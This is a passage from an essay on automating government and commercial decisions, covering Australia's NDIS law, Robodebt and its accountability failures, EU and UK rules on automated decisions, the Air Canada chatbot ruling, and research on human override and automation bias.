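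The law lists only a few provisions for automation, mostly about paying claims, price limits and sorting supports into groups. It doesn't list decisions about who may join the scheme or how large a new plan's budget should be. But the minister can add other provisions through an instrument that parliament can strike down. There is only a weak limit on adding provisions that involve discretion, because the minister need only be satisfied that automation is "appropriate".

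These rules are now law under Act No. 66 of 2026, the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2026). The last Senate amendments, in August, did not change the rules on automation, judging by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026). Some of the Act's amendments to the scheme had not yet taken effect at the start of October.

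Brennan and colleagues wrote in May that they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly let computers make discretionary decisions. They would generally forbid such decisions unless the result clearly benefits the person. They noticed that every example in the government's original memorandum involved rejecting a claim. The revised version adds the equipment approval, but in it the government still expects software to reject claims that would take someone over their plan's funding limit.

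The word "always" is a weakness in this design. If a man's claim would exceed his limit because someone stole from his plan, his case fits a listed circumstance, so the program can reject it without a person learning about the theft. According to the memorandum, a human would "likely" decide whether to pay more than the limit after a fraud, but by then the program would already have refused the man once. Sending cases that match nothing on the list to a person doesn't help someone whose case matches the list but is unusual in another way.

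Albania's plan to let an AI avatar choose government suppliers involves far more value judgement. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented the avatar, Diella, which had been an assistant on the state's online services portal since January, as the minister who would rid government tenders of corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so legal authority stayed with a person. The government said tender decisions would move to the system step by step. By the end of 2025 it had apparently published no contract award made by the system alone.

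In December 2025 a court placed the head of the state IT agency that had built Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated them on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case shows why automating the final choice might not remove corruption, though it is not evidence that anyone tampered with Diella. Someone still decides what the government will buy and which bidders qualify, and an official who writes a specification that only one company can meet has chosen the winner before the software evaluates any bids. Software can compare prices, but someone has to decide how much extra the government should pay for better quality or local jobs.

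### What people stop finding out

The tests so far treat the facts in a file as given, but people find out more when they expect to use what they learn. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans study an organisation that must give decision authority to either a worker or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the organisation wants, but a worker who doesn't make the decision has less reason to investigate, and the organisation may need what the worker would have found.

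A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. A caseworker who investigates finds the result she thinks right with probability e, and her effort reduces her payoff by e²/2. She values that result at 1. The software returns a result with probability p, and she values it at β, which is below 1 because it sometimes differs from what she would choose. If neither produces a result, she gets nothing.

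If she has final authority, she uses her own finding when she has one and the software's when she doesn't. Her payoff is

e + (1 − e)·p·β − e²/2

and she does best by choosing e = 1 − pβ. If the software has final authority, her finding counts only when the software returns nothing. Her payoff is then

p·β + (1 − p)·e − e²/2

and she does best by choosing e = 1 − p. With p at 0.9 and β at 0.8, she finds the answer in 28% of cases when she has authority but in only 10% when the software does. If an upgrade raises p to 0.99, those figures fall to 21% and 1%.

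Athey, Bryan and Gans conclude that an organisation that needs its workers to investigate is more likely to let them make the final decision. It may also invest less in the AI's reliability, or accept a somewhat biased AI, because people investigate more thoroughly when they can't rely on the software. Few public agencies could defend deliberately buying worse software. The more useful lesson is to hand over decisions for which the file already contains everything relevant, and to keep those for which someone has to seek further information, for example by phoning an employer.

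This argument is theoretical. Many caseworkers investigate because they think it is their job, whether or not they make the decision. Language-model agents also weaken the argument because they can contact the employer themselves. The problem remains where people tell a visiting nurse things they wouldn't put in a message, or where someone has to notice an empty fridge.

### What the law permits

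Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from subjecting a person to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, must meet stricter conditions.

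In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision based "solely" on automated processing if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make or end a contract. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led a bank to refuse a loan almost every time. If the Court of Justice had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the bureau would have had no decision to explain, and the lender couldn't have explained how the score was calculated. A company that sells scores or recommendations can therefore be legally making the decision, even if its customer signs the decision letter.

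In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The new wording would confirm that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The law firm Hogan Lovells, writing in mid-2026, thought the package might eventually clarify the rules but did not expect the EU to become as permissive as Britain. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the part of the package already in force changes the AI Act.

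The EU's Platform Work Directive gives firmer protection to drivers and couriers who work through platforms. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that is equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". The worker's consent does not change this. Because the rule covers suspensions, it seems to forbid software from blocking a driver's account by itself, even for a few days while staff investigate suspected fraud. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

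Britain, by contrast, replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The rules apply to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and whether involvement is meaningful depends on the facts of each arrangement. Under the safeguards listed in Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, organisations must tell people about the automated decision, let them put their case, offer human intervention and let them contest the result.

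In the EU, for example, an employer that wants software to reject job applicants must fit its system into one of the three exceptions. In Britain it can usually go ahead if it provides the safeguards, though strict limits remain if the software uses sensitive data. Clement-Jones (2025), a Liberal Democrat peer who tried to remove the change from the bill, objected that decisions based on postcode, nationality or sex would get the weaker protection. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, which does count as sensitive. Britain's data regulator has consulted on guidance, and Burges Salmon, in *Automated decision making* (2026), expected a statutory code of practice later in the year.

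American federal policy doesn't reserve any general class of decisions for people. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on high-impact AI requires agencies to test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these conditions must stop using the system, though its chief AI officer can grant a waiver. This approach suits an agency with good engineers and honest testing, but it is less helpful to an official deciding whether a particular decision should be off limits. The policy doesn't bind private firms.

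Australia has no general law on the subject. According to Brennan and colleagues, by 2024 it had 46 provisions in various acts that let a computer make decisions, and many of these provisions had no safeguards. The government consulted on a common framework after the royal commission on Robodebt recommended one, but The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) reports that the government has still not committed to introducing safeguards.

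Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 to regulate automated decisions by government agencies. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) says that it would make agencies disclose where they use such decisions, let humans override high-risk ones and give people a fast right to review. The bill would also forbid automating discretionary judgements, with exceptions, according to OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It may well not pass, because Chaney is not in the government. If it did, parliament would have to work out how the ban fits with the NDIS law it passed a few weeks before the bill was introduced.

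### Whether some decisions must always stay with people

These laws could change, but some scholars argue that certain decisions should stay with people whatever the law permits and however good the software becomes. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, develop what Zeynep Engin and David Hand had earlier called the "non-delegable core". It contains government decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need a moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. A human must take part in making these decisions, not just review the results afterwards.

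They argue that government needs someone who bears responsibility for a decision and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They leave open whether machines decide badly. Better software makes it harder for anyone to bear that responsibility, because officials become less able to question its results and more tempted to accept them, so improving the technology wouldn't shrink the core.

Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules, so the results are human decisions. They reply that the core consists of decisions for which nobody could write adequate rules beforehand, though that fits their fourth criterion better than the other three. The second is that one AI could check another, but they think this only adds a link to a chain that still doesn't end with a person. The third, which they take most seriously, is that a well-designed algorithm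 can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect and contest. They agree, but say that this improves the decision without making anyone answerable for it.

Administrative law suggests a different approach. Legislatures have long handed power to agencies that know more than they do and may have aims of their own. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) argues that the methods that keep such agencies in check could also work for AI. American law requires a legislature to give an agency a guiding principle, and to be especially clear when it hands over a major question. The agency must consider the evidence, hear from the public and give its real reasons. Even a judge without the expertise to assess an agency's chemistry can check whether it ignored half the studies.

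Caputo is writing about using AI to help govern AI, for example by proposing when a company should test its models for dangerous abilities, and he calls his analysis preliminary, so applying it to benefit claims takes some care. Agencies give real reasons partly because their officials dislike losing in court. Software has no such motive, so the people who run it would have to feel the consequences of losing. As noted earlier, a language model's explanation may also not match what caused its result, so asking it for reasons provides less assurance than it seems to.

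The non-delegable core seems too large. Read literally, "coercive power" covers every automatic speeding fine, and "fundamental rights" might cover Norway's child benefit, where involving a caseworker would mainly delay the payment. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. They add that decisions that look harmless individually can do damage in aggregate, as when a platform removes millions of posts. For those, they call for continuous monitoring instead of a person in every decision.

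The link between accountability and presence is also weaker than they suggest, because a person's presence at a decision is neither necessary for accountability nor enough to provide it. In English law, officials have for decades made decisions in a minister's name that the minister never sees, and the minister answers for them. In Australia's new aged care programme, an official was present at every funding decision for most of the first year but had to approve whatever level the formula set.

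These objections still leave a smaller set of decisions that people should make. When nobody can state the right answer in advance, nobody can properly approve the result beforehand. If the harm also can't be undone, as when an agency wrongly takes a child from her parents, a person has to judge the case at the time. Livermore's argument for keeping officials who can resist an unjust order is a reason to include the harshest uses of state power too, even where the rules are clear.

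Caputo also accepts that some matters may not be suitable for delegation. He suggests that people may need to set the thresholds for critical risks and the rules for autonomous military AI, or at least closely direct any AI that sets them, because human lives depend on them. He therefore disagrees with Engin and colleagues mostly about how many decisions belong in the core, and whether good procedures can replace a person in the rest.

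## Deciding who answers for the result

When an institution hands a class of decisions to software, it must also decide who will answer for them. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body owes it to the people affected to explain how a result came about, repair it if it is wrong, and bear the consequences of the error.

When a decision is delegated, one of these duties can go unmet while the others are met. If software refuses the woman whose employer paid her twice in one month, a call-centre worker may be able to explain the refusal but not reverse it. A reviewer may pay her without finding out why the software refused her. Or the agency may explain, pay and apologise, but the manager who approved the rule has already met his savings target and moved to a better job.

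Australia's Robodebt scheme broke all three duties, and a royal commission later documented how.

### How averaging created debts

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depends on what they actually earned in that fortnight. The tax office mostly has totals that employers report for a year or part of one. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015 and went fully online in September 2016, the Department of Human Services compared these totals with the earnings people had reported. If they differed and the person didn't explain why, the department divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

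Suppose a man earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses his job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that he earns nothing. Averaging turns his $13,000 into $500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. If his benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above $100, he now appears to have received $200 too much each fortnight. After 13 fortnights on benefits he has a debt of $2,600, although he told the truth and received exactly what the law allowed. (The benefit rule here is invented, but the method is the real one.)

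Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, he writes that at most about 10% of benefit recipients with earnings had a stable income over a year. Among those on youth payments, less than 3% did.

### Making people prove that they owed nothing

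Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years but used to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a chapter from a Senate inquiry, they could ask the employer for dates and amounts, and did about 20,000 of these reviews a year. In 2009–10, about a quarter of the mismatches had an innocent explanation.

From late 2016 the department started 10,000 to 20,000 reviews a week and left the checking to recipients. The department could legally compel an employer to produce pay records, but a recipient couldn't. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months, but it was now asking about pay from up to five years earlier.

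Staff also left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact. When someone didn't reply, the department averaged their income. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had put through the online system.

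Deanna Amato earned $24,811 from a café company in 2011–12, and partway through that year she became a full-time student and claimed a study benefit. The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) records that, years later, the department averaged her pay over the whole year, at $949.05 a fortnight, and wrote to an address she had left in 2014. Officers phoned twice and left messages. On 28 February 2018 one of them recorded a debt of $2,924.28, and the department added a penalty of $291.10. In September it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. She found out from her accountant the following January.

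When Amato phoned to ask about the debt, an officer checked it, found that the department had included two weeks for which it had never paid her, and cut the debt to $2,504.42, but left the averaging unchanged. The department asked her old employer for its records only after she sued in June 2019, and they arrived a week later. They showed that the department had overpaid her by $1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by $486.64 across two others. The correction took nearly 18 months, although the department could have obtained the records at any point by asking for them.

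### Why the scheme continued

The Department of Human Services ran the scheme, but the Department of Social Services was responsible for the benefits law. Lawyers repeatedly warned one department or the other.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers said averaging might not fit the law | Sent Cabinet a proposal that didn't mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
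| From 2017 | Tribunal members set aside debts based on averages | Recalculated those debts and kept averaging |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors said in a draft advice that the law did not permit it | Never had the advice finalised |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers said an average could not prove a debt in a case before the Federal Court | Recalculated that debt to zero, hoping to end the case |
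| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | Stopped relying on averages alone, two months later |

The law required officials to pay due regard to relevant tribunal rulings, and they could appeal against any they thought wrong. Human Services instead carried out each order for the one person it covered and ignored the tribunal's reasoning. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily use them.

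The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated in early 2017. Social Services gave him new advice from one of its own lawyers, which allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no law. When he pressed for earlier advice, senior officials gave him the 2014 document and falsely told him that the scheme had since changed. He reported in April that the system followed the law, and for the next two years ministers cited his report when anyone questioned the system.

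In November 2019 the government conceded Amato's case. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government admitted the debt, the penalty and the seizure of her tax refund were all unlawful. In May 2020 it promised refunds.

Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, reports 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to refund or cancel $1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 brought the overall cost to $2.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion.

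### What happened to the people responsible

Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She described dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and remarkably little interest in how it would affect the people it targeted. The Ombudsman, the tribunal and other watchdogs had done almost nothing to hinder it. A sealed chapter of her report named people she thought other bodies should investigate.

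Six of those names went to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that the commission's inspector found this decision flawed because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found that the other four people investigated, including Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly. Morrison had approved the scheme's development as minister for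 social services and later became prime minister. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* adds that 16 people were referred to the Australian Public Service Commission. In 2024 that body announced that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it couldn't discipline those who had already left.

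All the investigations are over, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The public got an explanation in 2023, eight years after the first pilots, and people got their money back. The consequences of the errors fell mostly on recipients and then on taxpayers.

### Sinks and crumple zones

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies describes an accountability sink, an arrangement in which a decision harms someone but nobody has to answer for it or can change it. One of his examples is an airline gate worker who has to tell passengers about a decision but can only apologise for it. Davies thinks a person is accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

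The theory fits the lower levels of Robodebt well. The officer who recorded Amato's debt was following a manual, which told staff to treat the average as accurate enough once they had searched the file and failed to reach the person by phone, so shouting at that officer would have achieved nothing. The theory explains the upper levels less well, because several people there knew about the legal problem and could have raised it with someone able to stop the scheme. Davies's accountability sinks can form without anyone intending them, but officials kept this one going by omitting awkward words from a proposal and not finalising awkward advice.

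Another danger is that the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because it protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew mishandled the plane. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on a design that had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

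For the first few years, the blame for Robodebt fell mainly on recipients. Ministers portrayed them as undeserving, and the department charged them a penalty on the assumption that they had misreported their income. Investigators later blamed senior officials. Elish's account implies that front-line staff would take the blame. They did have to deal with the distress the system caused, and their union told the Senate inquiry that they knew it was deeply flawed. Elish's warning fits Australia's aged care system better, since an official there signs each funding decision but must approve the level the formula sets. It would also fit a reviewer who has fallen into approving everything.

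In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) accept that bringing AI into an office can leave gaps in responsibility, but they think these gaps are avoidable because they come from choices about how to design the software and the institution around it. In their account, officials in a bureaucracy give up much of their discretion and follow the rules, and in return they carry little of the blame for the results. This exchange is fair only if the blame passes to someone higher in the hierarchy whom others can reward or punish, which rules out software.

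They propose three conditions for using AI in government:

- Clear and just lines of accountability must lead to humans.
- People who work with the system must be able to verify that it is functioning correctly.
- The system must not make the bureaucracy worse at carrying out the law legitimately or at providing long-term stability.

Robodebt is good evidence for Schmitz and Bryson's main claim, because it involved no AI. The calculation was division, which any clerk could have checked, and people made every choice that kept complaints from reaching someone who could act on them. Robodebt also shows that their conditions aren't sufficient. Lines of accountability led to departmental heads and ministers throughout, and staff could see that the system was wrong, but the people at the top wanted the savings. Schmitz and Bryson hope to make any design that lets responsibility disappear look plainly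 negligent. That would give critics a standard to cite, but it wouldn't make a minister listen to them. Their second condition may also be harder to meet with a large language model than with division.

### Records that outsiders can test

Automation could make officials easier to hold to account. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American government has been in a trap since the age of the railways. It needs experts to deal with complicated problems, but judges, legislators and the public can't follow the experts' work, so they have demanded more procedure to compensate. Changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble, a process that is unlikely to have made the decision much easier to follow.

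Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", so that outsiders can work out why it made a decision and who was responsible. He thinks AI could make this much easier by translating technical material and letting courts and citizens query very large files. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. If an update to the system effectively amended the rule it applies, the agency would have to follow the process for amending a rule. Judges would defer to an agency because it had audited its software to a set standard, rather than because of its expertise. One audit can cover many decisions, so oversight wouldn't have to grow as fast as the caseload.

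This kind of test would have exposed Robodebt quickly. The department had old files in which officers had confirmed people's fortnightly pay with employers. It could have run the averaging rule on a few hundred of them and counted the false debts. Testing officials takes much longer, and they may decide more carefully when they know someone is checking.

Better records alone might not have helped. Amato's file records, to the minute, when officers took each step, and the government eventually gave the royal commission more than 958,000 documents. But hardly anyone outside government could see this material until a court case or the commission forced its release. Deferring to audits also looks risky. The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation was an audit of a kind, and officials misled him and then used his report to defend the scheme for two years. An audit deserves deference only if the auditor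 can get the evidence without relying on the people being audited.

A complete record may also contain reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. Social Services obtained its 2017 legal advice to defend a scheme that was already running. A language model's explanations could mislead in the same way, but staff can partly check them. If the model gives a missing payslip as the reason for refusing a claim, staff can add the payslip and run the claim again. If the model still refuses the claim, the missing payslip wasn't the whole reason.

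### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the same website with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow the reduction after the trip. He flew and then applied, and the airline refused.

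In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. He found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

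This was a small claim, and it doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave advice, and the airline itself refused the refund. But the reasoning should carry over easily to software that makes the decision. A chatbot has no money to pay Moffatt and nothing to lose by misleading him, so holding it separately responsible would have left him with nobody to claim from. If an outside supplier's product was at fault, the firm can pay its customer and then take the matter up with the supplier.

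### Four owners

An institution can avoid much of this by naming an owner for each part of the arrangement before it switches the software on.

| Part | Suitable owner | What the owner must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | A senior official in the body with legal power to set it | Defend it in public and change it |
| The data | The body that uses the data, with a named contact at the body that supplied it | Show that the data suit the purpose and get errors corrected at the source |
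| The individual result | The body that issues the decision | Explain it, correct it and pay what it owes |
| The power to stop the system | Someone senior who doesn't depend on its savings | Suspend it without the rule owner's consent |

The owner of the rule needs to hear when it fails. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for telling the head of Social Services about significant tribunal decisions. It also recommended that officials who receive draft legal advice have it finalised within three months or record why they hadn't, which would have made the solicitors' 2018 advice harder to shelve. Another recommendation was to publish business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Agencies can neglect such recommendations, as the Ombudsman's finding on aged care showed.

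Robodebt shows why a body that uses another body's data also has to answer for them. The tax office's totals may have been accurate for tax purposes, but they couldn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The tax office told the Senate inquiry that nobody had consulted it on the design. In the Dutch case of the misregistered car, the data were wrong at the source, so the supplying body has to correct them.

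Only one body should answer for each individual result, even if someone else's data or software caused it, because if several bodies are responsible, each can send the affected person on to the next. That body shouldn't pass the responsibility down to a junior official who can't change anything. By Davies's test, such an official isn't accountable for the decision, even if they signed the letter.

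Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, then resumed it. The department had promised savings from the scheme, so it was badly placed to decide whether the scheme should run at all. The royal commission suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions across government, but authority to monitor a system doesn't include authority to stop it. Someone must also have the authority to stop it, and the institution should appoint a successor whenever that person leaves.

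## Giving a person the power to override

An organization can correct its decisions only if someone inside it can change them. Suppose the benefits office lets officials override the system, and the woman whose employer paid her twice in one month manages to reach one. Whether she gets her money still depends on several things that permission to override doesn't settle.

The official needs information that the software lacks, in this case that the two payments cover two months' work. She needs time to find that out and enough knowledge of payrolls to see why it matters. The law has to let her depart from the software's result. Australian law doesn't let an aged care assessor do this when she disagrees with a funding level. Disagreeing also must not create extra work for her or count against her. If she has to justify every override in writing but can agree with one click, she will probably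 agree more often, especially if her manager treats overrides as mistakes.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, adds that reviewers must want to prevent harm. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in lending and human resources. The experiment used two AI systems, only one of which had safeguards against bias. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Such reviewers could leave an unfair result in place even if they had enough time and authority to change it.

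### A power that clerks hardly used

In 2014 Poland began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. It used 24 facts about each person, some from an interview. When clerks asked what was keeping someone out of work, they had to match the answer to one of 22 options. The software put about 30% of people in the group with the most serious difficulties, such as illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

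The Polish government meant the software to advise, and clerks could reject its result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics showed that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. Clerks rarely overrode the software mostly because they lacked time to think about individual decisions, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

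Even if every override was right, the clerks can't have corrected more than 1% of the results. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres said the software was useless in their daily work, so the low rate doesn't mean clerks were happy with it. In many offices the computer's result was in effect the final decision, while in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, traces clerks' oversight to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology, and criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human attention. The government decided to scrap the system by the end of 2019, after the Constitutional Court ruled against the way it had authorised the use of people's data.

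Overriding a recommendation can be risky for the decision-maker even without pressure from a manager. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, an account of the research, that recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't just responding to new information. Albright's results fit the idea that judges can share the blame for a released defendant's crime only if they followed the recommendation.

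### Where the review takes place

Only a review before the decision takes effect can stop a wrong refusal from doing harm, but this is also the most expensive kind of review. At 15 minutes per file, reviewing 1,000 refusals a week takes 250 hours, or the work of about seven officials. An agency that bought software to save those hours will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

The work is monotonous too, and people become less vigilant when errors are rare. Security staff who X-ray luggage have the same problem, so their scanners sometimes display a fictional weapon and then show whether the screener spotted it. A benefits office could similarly plant wrong results among its files, as long as it removes them before any letters go out.

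An agency can save time by having officials review only the cases the software flags, such as those with conflicting records. But this works only if the software flags the difficult cases. It wouldn't flag the early payday, because the wage record is complete and the total is plainly over the limit. Applicants and call-centre staff therefore need a way to flag cases too.

Someone can also supervise the system as a whole by checking samples of its decisions and watching the rates of refusals and overrides. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, and its early-payday rule causes a wrong refusal in one case out of 200. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about five wrong refusals, which might be enough for an alert reviewer to notice the pattern. The other 495 or so people would go unpaid until the agency searched for them. EDPS objects that sampling misses such cases and finds errors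 only after they have happened. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low.

People who review one case at a time can miss a change to the whole system. In June 2017 the tool that US immigration authorities used for detention decisions stopped recommending release. Recommendations to detain became much more common, but officers overrode them only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone.

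### Following the machine too readily

Early research on automation bias mostly concerned pilots and other operators of automated controls. It also covered cases where people missed a problem because no alarm had sounded. By 2010 researchers had found that the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer too readily to algorithms in public administration, in three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Civil servants took part in the last one. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. This is only partly reassuring, since people may defer too much to both.

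In the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. They took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

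Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes have been less reassuring. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to about 46% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong.

Newer work finds the same weakness with language models. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73% on diagnostic accuracy, and the others averaged 85%.

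People can also ignore good advice. In an experiment with 50 American doctors, Goh and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. These were small experiments with written cases, and the models were much weaker than today's. Better models make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may be less prepared to catch those that remain.

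Showing reviewers the software's reasons doesn't reliably help. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. It also cites work in which well-designed explanations reduced overreliance, so the effect seems to depend largely on the design. A more promising approach is to have officials record their own decision before they see the software's. Two officials could also decide without knowing each other's answer. Both methods take extra time, so they suit decisions that can do serious harm.

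Making reviewers answer for their decisions has a mixed record. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites evidence that accountability to others reduces automation bias, and suggests that this matters for elected judges. But Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal, and the rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed. Public scrutiny seems to have made the judges more cautious about overriding recommendations, but no better at deciding when to do so.

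### When an override improves the result

For a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong result adds a correct decision, and overriding a right one removes a correct decision. Suppose officials make N overrides, and a share p of the results they override were wrong. They add Np correct decisions and lose N(1 − p), so the number of correct decisions changes by

N(2p − 1)

Suppose officials override 100 automated decisions. If 40 of those decisions were wrong, the officials correct 40 and spoil the 60 that were right, a net loss of 20 correct decisions. If 70 were wrong, there is a net gain of 40. The officials break even when half the decisions they override were wrong.

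Letting an official override fairly accurate software improves decisions only if she can pick out cases where it is more likely to be wrong than right. If the software gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, an official who overrides 100 at random will, on average, correct 5 errors and introduce 95. To break even, she has to find cases where an error is ten times as likely as usual, or fifty times if an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1%. An official who has seen a claimant's payslips can easily do this, but one who just has a bad feeling about a file probably can't.

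The formula doesn't fit decisions with more than two possible results. An official choosing among eight levels of care funding could replace one wrong level with another.

### What judges did with a risk score

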